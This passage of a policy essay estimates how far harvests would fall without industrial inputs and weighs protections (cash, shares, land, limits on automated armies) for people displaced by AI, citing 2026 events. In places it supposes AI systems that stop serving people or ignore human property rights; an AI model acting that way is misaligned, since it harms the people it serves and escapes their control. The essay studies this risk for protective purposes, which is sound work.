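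Nitrogen fertiliser is harder to replace. Factories make it from air and, usually, natural gas. Estimates suggest it feeds about 40% to 50% of humanity. Manure and crops such as beans also supply nitrogen, but not nearly enough to support today's yields.

Irrigation depends partly on electricity. Irrigated land is about a fifth of the world's cultivated area and grows 40% of its food. Farmers whose canals carry river water downhill to the fields could keep irrigating without power, but those who pump from deep wells could not.

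Seed would be a problem mainly for maize. Most maize farmers plant hybrids, whose saved seed gives a poorer crop, so they buy new seed every season. Older varieties breed true, but Moersdorf and colleagues warn that there may not be enough of their seed to plant all of today's cropland.

People with time and access to resources could meet all of these needs. After all, people built the food system that existed before AI. If a separate economy could get gas, metal and land, it could have its own fertiliser plants and seed companies, and it wouldn't have to farm as people did in 1900.

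### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far crop yields would fall if farmers lost all access to industry. They considered a worldwide power failure after a solar storm, a nuclear attack on power grids, a cyber-attack or an extreme pandemic. Their scenario also fits an AI-run economy that stopped supplying people, if people couldn't run any industry of their own.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and collected data on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They built a statistical model that related each crop's yield to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, while controlling for climate and soil. They fitted the model to 80% of the cells and checked it on the rest. Then they used it to calculate what each cell would produce without the industrial inputs.

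In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel for their machines, but only about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser and about a tenth of the usual pesticides. Electric and diesel pumps have stopped. From the second year, the stocks of diesel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and farmers rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, second year |
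|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most where farming is most industrialised. In North America and Oceania, they fall by about 30% in the first year and almost 48% in the second. In Europe and South America, the loss grows from about 25% to 44%, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Asia loses around 32% and Africa around 26%, with little change between the two years. African farmers lose less because many of them already use little fertiliser or machinery, which is also why their harvests are often poor.

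The real losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seed, farmers' skills and the supply of tools. It also overestimates yields in places where they are already low, so it may understate Africa's losses. Oddly, it predicts that rice yields would rise by over 10% without pesticides. It also compares places that use few inputs with places that use many. Farmers who had just lost their fertiliser might do worse than those who have always managed without it, who have suitable seed and know how to farm that way.

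Other estimates do little to narrow the range. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), an earlier thesis that used the same approach, found losses of 10–30% in the first year and 34–43% later. *Catastrophic risks to food*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, puts the loss at up to 48%. This is little independent confirmation, because several of Moersdorf's co-authors work at ALLFED and 48% is also the figure Moersdorf and colleagues give for the worst-hit crops. An older literature review cited by Moersdorf and colleagues put the loss at 60%.

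### How many people that would feed

A rough calculation turns these losses into numbers of people. The world's edible crops contain about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, before any losses. Suppose a quarter goes to waste or has to be kept for seed, and a person needs 2,100 kilocalories a day. If yields fall by a fraction $d$, the number of people that the harvest could feed is

$$N = 8.2 \text{ billion} \times \frac{5{,}000 \times (1-d) \times 0.75}{2{,}100}$$

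Around 40% of crop calories now go to animal feed, biofuel and other uses, so the table also shows what would happen if that continued. The table doesn't count the meat and milk people would get in return.

| Fall in yields | People fed if they eat all the crops | People fed if 40% goes to other uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 billion | 8.8 billion |
| 45% | 8.1 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 60% | 5.9 billion | 3.5 billion |

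The second-year crop losses estimated by Moersdorf and colleagues average about 45% when weighted by calories. A world without industrial farming could therefore just about feed everyone if people ate nearly all the crops themselves and shared them perfectly. This is very optimistic, because people doing heavy farm work need more than 2,100 kilocalories a day, and more of the food would rot without trucks and refrigeration.

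Historical yields suggest a lower number. In 1900, before factories made nitrogen fertiliser from air, farmers fed about 1.6 billion people on roughly half of today's cropland. At the same yields, today's cropland would feed a little over three billion. Modern crop varieties and knowledge should help farmers do better than that, so the plausible range is something like three to eight billion. A figure near the middle would leave two or three billion people without food.

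Even the bottom of the range is far from extinction, but who survived would depend on where the food was. A village in Uganda that had never used fertiliser might be barely affected by losing access to it, while a city such as London would need food from people who had little to spare.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A smaller interruption recently showed how quickly a loss of fertiliser and fuel affects food. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iran stopped ships from countries it considered enemies passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait has been effectively closed since 28 February 2026. Traffic fell by more than 95%, according to The Irish Times' *The world’s next food crisis may have already begun* (2026), just before farmers in the northern hemisphere were due to sow spring crops.

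Five Gulf countries accounted for 34% of world trade in urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, in 2024. Erkul and Seker (2026), in *Strait of Hormuz disruptions may boost food inflation*, interviewed Máximo Torero, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in June. Three and a half months after the closure, he said, it had contributed to the following price rises:

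| Product | Rise in price |
|---|---|
| Urea | 55% |
| Oil | 50% |
| Natural gas | 25% |
| Soybeans | 25% |
| Maize | 9% |
| Wheat | 8% |
| Rice | 2–9% |

Grain prices rose much less than fertiliser prices because stocks were good and people were still eating the previous harvest, but the damage to later harvests had already begun. In June the head of the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development said that fuel and fertiliser prices were leading farmers around the world to delay planting (The Irish Times, *UN agency chief warns of coming food crisis due to Iran war*, 2026). Torero thought some loss of yield was unavoidable even if the strait reopened, because crops that don't get fertiliser at the right time can't make up for it later. He said a global food price crisis was possible within six to twelve months (FoodIngredientsFirst, *FAO warns of looming "agri-food crisis" amid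 Strait of Hormuz disruption*).

By October, the United States and Iran had still not agreed to a UN-backed plan to let fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz. An official overseeing the plan said they had only weeks to agree before parts of Asia and Africa risked a food security crisis (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*). In November, a senior official warned that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity (AFP, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*). That is equal to about a seventh of the 318 million people the World Food Programme expected to face crisis levels of hunger in 2026.

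Fertiliser prices jumped within months, but nearly nine months after the closure UN officials were still mostly warning about future hunger. This is an encouraging sign of how long stocks can delay a crisis, but the test was mild. Most urea stays in the country that makes it, so the Gulf's exports are only about a tenth of world production, whereas Moersdorf and colleagues assume that nearly all fertiliser disappears. Farmers elsewhere could also still buy some fertiliser at a higher price. Those in Brazil and Australia, two of the Gulf's biggest customers, can outbid those in poor countries, so the worst shortages may occur far from the places that lost their usual supplier.

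### Sudden withdrawal and slow neglect

Suppose the AI systems that ran refineries, ports and power grids stopped serving people within a week. The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months. If people rationed diesel, they would have perhaps a year's supply for farm machinery, and they would have to spend that year preparing to farm without it.

It is hard to see how people could start feeding themselves in time. Ploughing all the world's cropland would take about 320 million cattle at Moersdorf and colleagues' rate of one animal for every five hectares. The world has around 1.5 billion cattle, but few have pulled a plough, and hungry people would be slaughtering them. Governments would also have to move millions of people from cities to farms while keeping order and sharing out the remaining grain. Countries might ban food exports for fear that they could not buy food later,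 which would starve importing countries even if the world had enough.

Cuba and North Korea both lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser around 1990. In Cuba, average food intake fell by perhaps a third, and more than 50,000 people developed nerve damage linked to poor diet. But the government kept rationing food, farmers went back to oxen, city dwellers planted gardens, and there was no famine. North Korea had a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Cuba's experience shows that a sudden loss of supplies doesn't have to end in mass death. But Cuba could still import some food, which no country could do if the whole world lost its industry at once.

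Slow neglect would be much easier to survive. A 45% fall in yields over thirty years would average about 2% a year, while better farming has recently been raising yields by a little over 1% a year. People would have time to take over abandoned fertiliser plants, breed seed and train their children to farm. Some regions would still go hungry, especially those that import much of their food, but others could see the problem coming.

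The two could also happen one after the other, which would be worse than either alone. Suppose AI-run farms sold food so cheaply for forty years that nearly all human farmers went out of business. Their children would never learn to farm, and the old tractors would rust. If the cheap food then stopped, people would be far less able to feed themselves than they are today.

### Losing the land

Losing access to land is more dangerous than losing any other input, because people can't farm without it, even if they have seed, oxen, time and a lifetime's experience. They could also lose land alone, for example if an AI company took over farmland but kept the nearby power stations and ports running.

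People who had lost industrial inputs would be especially vulnerable, because they would need more land just as the AI economy was expanding. With yields 45% lower, growing the same amount of food would take over a third of a hectare of cropland per person instead of a fifth.

It is uncertain whether the two economies would clash. A commenter on *The conservation ethic in AI 2040*, an online essay, expects minerals and energy to become scarce but doubts that early AGI would need more than 1% of the planet's surface. That is about 5 million square kilometres, which would take up almost a third of all cropland if it all fell on cropland. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a paper on how governments could share the gains from AI, warns that two economies on one finite planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operates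 entirely in space. In such a conflict, sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights altogether.

People could also lose their land lawfully. Colonial governments in Africa charged a cash tax on each hut, partly to force farmers who grew their own food to work for wages in mines and on plantations. A tax payable only in the AI economy's money would be worse, because nobody would be offering wages. A family that fed itself could lose its farm for failing to pay. A family that owned land made valuable by AI industry could sell a small part and pay the tax for years. But tenants would have nothing to sell, and once rents rose as they do in Barnett's model for Epoch AI, their landlord would have a strong reason to replace them with solar panels.

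Many of the people best able to farm without industry have the weakest legal claims to land. Governments have registered titles to only about a tenth of Africa's rural land, and most families there farm under local custom. Custom protects them while neighbours and chiefs respect it, but an AI company with a lease from the national government may ignore it. Landless labourers in South Asia are worse off. They know how to grow rice, but they would have to get hold of someone else's land to grow it for themselves.

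## Would institutions respond in time?

A landless labourer with no one to rely on needs a law that provides him with food or land, and he can most easily get one while those in power still need him. A law that might pass within a few weeks while people have leverage might be impossible to pass once they have lost it. A great deal therefore depends on whether people lose their livelihoods before or after they lose their leverage.

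### Whether income or leverage goes first

Suppose people become convinced in year $t_c$ that they need protection, that winning it takes them $d$ years, and that their leverage runs out in year $t_L$. They succeed if

$$t_c + d < t_L$$

In one hypothetical country, AI takes over most office work in the 2030s, but soldiers, police officers and power-station engineers are still human, and millions of unemployed people can vote. They start demanding a guaranteed income in 2035 and win it in 2039, six years before they would have lost their leverage. A second country automates its army and police during a war in the 2030s, while most people still have good jobs. The jobs disappear twenty years later, and people demand the same guaranteed income from a government that has nothing to fear from them.

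Today's AI is much better at office work than at physical work, and armies still depend on people, so the first country's path looks more likely for now. But people who lose their jobs lose some of their leverage along with their income, because they can no longer strike. They would still have their votes, and soldiers would still come from families like theirs.

People who lose their jobs might also be too few to win a vote on their own. If 3% of workers lost their jobs permanently each year, the unemployed would remain a minority for over sixteen years, and the majority who still had wages would have to agree to support them. The hungry in Bihar were in a similar position. The best hope is that people with jobs would agree because they expected to lose their own.

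Prosperity could delay people in becoming convinced that institutions need to act. If wages rose for years before collapsing, as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers would have little reason to campaign for a guaranteed income during those years. Meanwhile, reliance on AI would become harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. A country that had trained no pilots or tax inspectors for fifteen years couldn't quickly return to human ones when voters changed their minds.

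However, prosperity would also make protection easier to afford. During a boom, a government could give everyone shares of newly created wealth without taking anything people already had. That is an easier vote to win than a tax rise in a slump. It's hard to say whether this would make up for people feeling less urgency.

### How quickly governments start and stop payments

The pandemic showed that $d$ can be very short. On 27 March 2020, the United States enacted a law providing for cash payments, typically $1,200 per adult, and within three weeks it had paid more than 80 million people. Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, began paying informal workers by mobile phone that April, and later used machine learning on phone records to find the people most in need. About one person in six worldwide received at least one cash payment during the pandemic.

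Those governments still needed their people, though. They wanted workers to return when the lockdowns ended, and many faced elections. The payments are good evidence that a government can act quickly if it wants to, but we can infer little from them about what a government without those reasons would do.

They were also temporary. In 2021 the United States paid most parents a monthly child benefit, but Congress let it lapse after December. By the official measure that counts government benefits as income, child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic payments had also ended.

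In November 2025, a budget dispute in Congress interrupted food benefits for about 42 million Americans, the programme's first nationwide lapse in six decades. Two federal judges ordered the administration to use emergency funds. The administration agreed to pay part of the benefits, appealed an order to pay them in full, and told states that had already paid in full to undo the payments. Some states spent their own money, and food banks helped many families. Full benefits resumed after the dispute ended on 12 November.

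The recipients had a legal claim to the food and had done nothing to lose it. What protected them was that other people and institutions could press for the money or replace it, so the interruption lasted weeks and not years. Suppose a benefit has a 2% chance of being interrupted in any year. If people can get it restored within two weeks, most will manage on savings and help from others. If they have no way to restore it, the chance that they get through fifty years without losing it is only

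$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

### Which protections would last

Cash benefits are the quickest to set up and the easiest to end, since a government only has to stop sending them. They would be useful in an emergency, but people who have lost their leverage would be unwise to rely on them alone.

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would at least grow as the companies grew. The closest model is Alaska, which has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to a bill published by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Payments fell even though Alaskans could vote, but no legislature has abolished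 the dividend in more than forty years, probably because every voter would notice.

Shares in people's own names would be somewhat safer than government payments, because a government would have to confiscate them or tax them heavily instead of leaving a payment out of the budget. They would be safer still if ordinary people held the same class of shares as generals, ministers and company directors, because a ruler couldn't cancel that class without cancelling his own supporters' shares too. But he could still freeze selected accounts if all the shares were entries in a database he controlled. The companies could also stop paying dividends, or move their profitable business into a new company that ordinary people didn't own.

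People might also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state-owned companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed money, and a few investors built up large stakes. A ban on selling would prevent this, though it might also stop a family from selling shares to pay for an operation.

Land can protect its owners from rising food prices in a way that shares can't. If AI companies bid up the price of farmland, food becomes more expensive, but a family with its own field can eat what it grows or collect the higher rent. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan transferred land from landlords to their tenants, and the new owners mostly kept it. Those governments acted partly because they feared communist revolts, and people might no longer have that leverage. Land also doesn't help people in cities who can't reach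 it, farm it or rent it out.

Taxes on AI raise money but don't determine who receives it. People with enough leverage over the state could get the money spent on feeding them. Without that leverage, the tax would make the state richer and even less dependent on them. A tax on replacing workers might do more to protect their power, because it would slow job losses. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important industries, and restricting the assets that AI systems can own. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

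Legal limits on automating armies and government would protect people from famine indirectly, by preserving the leverage over rulers that makes their other promises reliable. A law might require human officers to command every armed unit, or human officials to approve any order that cuts off a district's food payments. A determined ruler could break such a law. But while he could stop payments overnight, replacing an army takes years and many people would notice, so they would have some time to react while he still needed soldiers. The limits are weakest in wartime, when a government can argue that they will make it lose to an enemy that doesn't observe them, so rival countries would probably need to accept inspections of one another's forces.

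It seems best to combine cash, property and limits on automated force. Cash can keep people fed while they win property, and the limits can keep that property worth having. All three are much easier to obtain before people lose their leverage, and only the limits would do much to slow that loss.

### Whether redistribution makes people more dependent

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution solves an economic problem by making a political one worse. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, people no longer need the economy to serve them, but they become completely dependent on the state. The state no longer needs their taxes and has a new way to control them.

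Suppose a nurse pays $12,000 a year in tax. If she leaves the country or goes on strike, the government loses money. After AI replaces her, she pays no tax and receives $20,000 a year in benefits. The government would now save $20,000 a year if she left, and it can threaten to stop her payments if she protests.

The best answer is that she became dependent when she lost her job, and the benefits only determine whether she eats. Going without them would not give her more power over the government, and she would be too busy looking for food to take part in politics. Pensioners rely heavily on the state too, but they keep their political influence because they vote.

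Giving citizens the AI companies' shares and taxing their dividends would restore little of the influence taxpayers once had over governments, even though revenue would again come from citizens. Governments had to take taxpayers seriously partly because people could work less, hide their income or leave. Shareholders couldn't stop the machines by refusing to work, so a government with an obedient army could take the dividends directly.

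The objection is therefore right that payments can't preserve people's power. That is a reason to also give people property and protect elections and human control of the army, not to refuse the payments. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would argue faithfully for a person's interests. These delegates might help people notice a threat to their food supply sooner, which would make $t_c$ earlier, provided that neither the government nor an AI company controlled what the delegates told them.

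### People in countries that own little AI

Everything so far assumes that people have some claim on a government that can tax or own AI companies, but most of the world's population doesn't. An American who loses her job can vote for a candidate who promises a share of OpenAI's profits, but a Filipino who loses his call-centre job to the same company's software can't.

Workers in poorer countries might lose their income to automation in rich countries before their own countries had automated much. Outsourcing employs about 1.8 million people in the Philippines. Migrants also send home roughly $685 billion a year to low- and middle-income countries, about three times what those countries receive in aid. They would have less to send if AI replaced them in the rich countries where they work. Governments in poorer countries would still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, so their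 citizens might keep leverage over them for longer than Americans would over theirs. But those governments might have little to give. In 2020, rich countries spent hundreds of dollars per person on social support during the pandemic, while the poorest spent only a few.

Poorer countries could tax the AI services their residents buy. But in June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital companies after the United States broke off trade talks over it, and a country as poor as Malawi would presumably find such pressure much harder to resist.

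They could also buy shares in AI companies early. Norway has no leading AI company, but its public fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in many companies that profit from AI. Food aid for all 21 million people in Malawi would cost about $2.5 billion a year, at the World Food Programme's cost of $118 per person. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need $50 billion to cover that, several times the country's annual output. If AI shares rose a hundredfold, $500 million of them bought now would be enough. That is still a lot for such a poor country, and nobody knows whether the shares will rise that much.

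Foreign shareholders would also have a weak claim if the country where the companies were based turned against them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The invasion gave them a strong reason, but the freeze showed that access to wealth held abroad depends on foreign governments. Without such investments, people in poor countries could rely only on aid, which already falls far short of what the hungry need, or on an international agreement that gave them a legal share of AI revenue.

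### Policy at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had no law that paid the public a share of their profits. The most ambitious proposal was Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June. It would require firms with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to give half their equity to a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The fund would pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. That would buy a healthy diet for about eight months at the World Bank's average price of $4.28 a day.

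TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. The Congressional Research Service's August report, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. The bill will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

The companies have made smaller offers. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and businesses that use AI, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that its returns could go to American households. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed giving the government 5% of the company and suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of 50%, the yearly payment would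 be about $100 per person. The payment might still become valuable if the shares rose tenfold or more.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. If so, the public might be giving up some control over the companies for a small income, which would be a bad trade for people whose main protection is their leverage.

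Other proposals are less developed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI firms to support displaced workers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published an agenda in November that includes new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026). Employee ownership would do little for people without jobs. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, responded that the agenda did too little to prevent the gains from becoming concentrated, and suggested rewarding companies that keep human workers.

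Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan concerns control more than income. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need permission from Congress to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. AI companies' boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the plan as a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill.

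The US government already owns shares in many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration acquired them without approval from Congress. The stakes include about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has considered buying a stake in Nvidia too. Citizens have no right to a dividend from these shares. A state that earned its money this way would need taxpayers less, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

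Some American children do have shares of their own. Under a 2025 law, parents can open an account for a child born between 2025 and 2028, and the government puts in $1,000 to invest in American shares. Companies associated with AI make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A child whose account followed that index would own about $400 of shares in those companies. This is far too little to live on, but the government could add to the accounts without creating a new system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wants to put any AI shares the government obtains into these accounts.

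The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed in September, does nothing about income. Its four commitments, listed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, cover internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside audits and a board committee. None mentions wages, taxes or ownership, and the accord isn't legally enforceable.

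Voters have started to respond. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is encouraging evidence that people will use their votes before they lose their incomes. But many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills or a nearby data centre, and it's unclear what Congress will do with its mandate.

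### Early signs

Wages might give little warning of a collapse, so it would help to track several measures. The table lists some for the United States, with approximate recent values.

| Measure | Recent value | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of business income | 54% in late 2025, the lowest since 1947 | A fall of several points within a few years |
| Payroll taxes as a share of federal revenue | One third | A steep fall while revenue from AI companies rises |
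| Work at the federal minimum wage needed to buy a day's healthy diet | Less than an hour | Several hours, or no work available |
| Soldiers and police officers | 2 million | A rapid fall with no loss of military or police strength |
| Time taken to restore an interrupted food benefit | Less than three weeks in November 2025 | Months |

Labour's share of income is an imperfect measure because it began falling long before modern AI, and wages can rise while it falls. It reflects people's leverage more than whether they can eat. The amount of food a low-paid worker can buy is a much better indicator of hunger. Payroll taxes are a better guide than income taxes to how much the government depends on workers, because income taxes also cover dividends and capital gains, which could rise sharply as wages disappeared.

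Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Governments don't routinely collect such figures but could start by requiring large companies to report them. The figures would be particularly useful in a boom, when wages and tax receipts might look healthy.

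Financial markets might react sooner than wages because investors look ahead. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects the approach of AGI to push up AI companies' share prices and perhaps interest rates, though he warns that markets are prone to booms and busts. A rise in both would be weak evidence about when people will lose their jobs, but it could still be a good time to give people shares in AI companies, because the shares would soon cost much more if investors were right.
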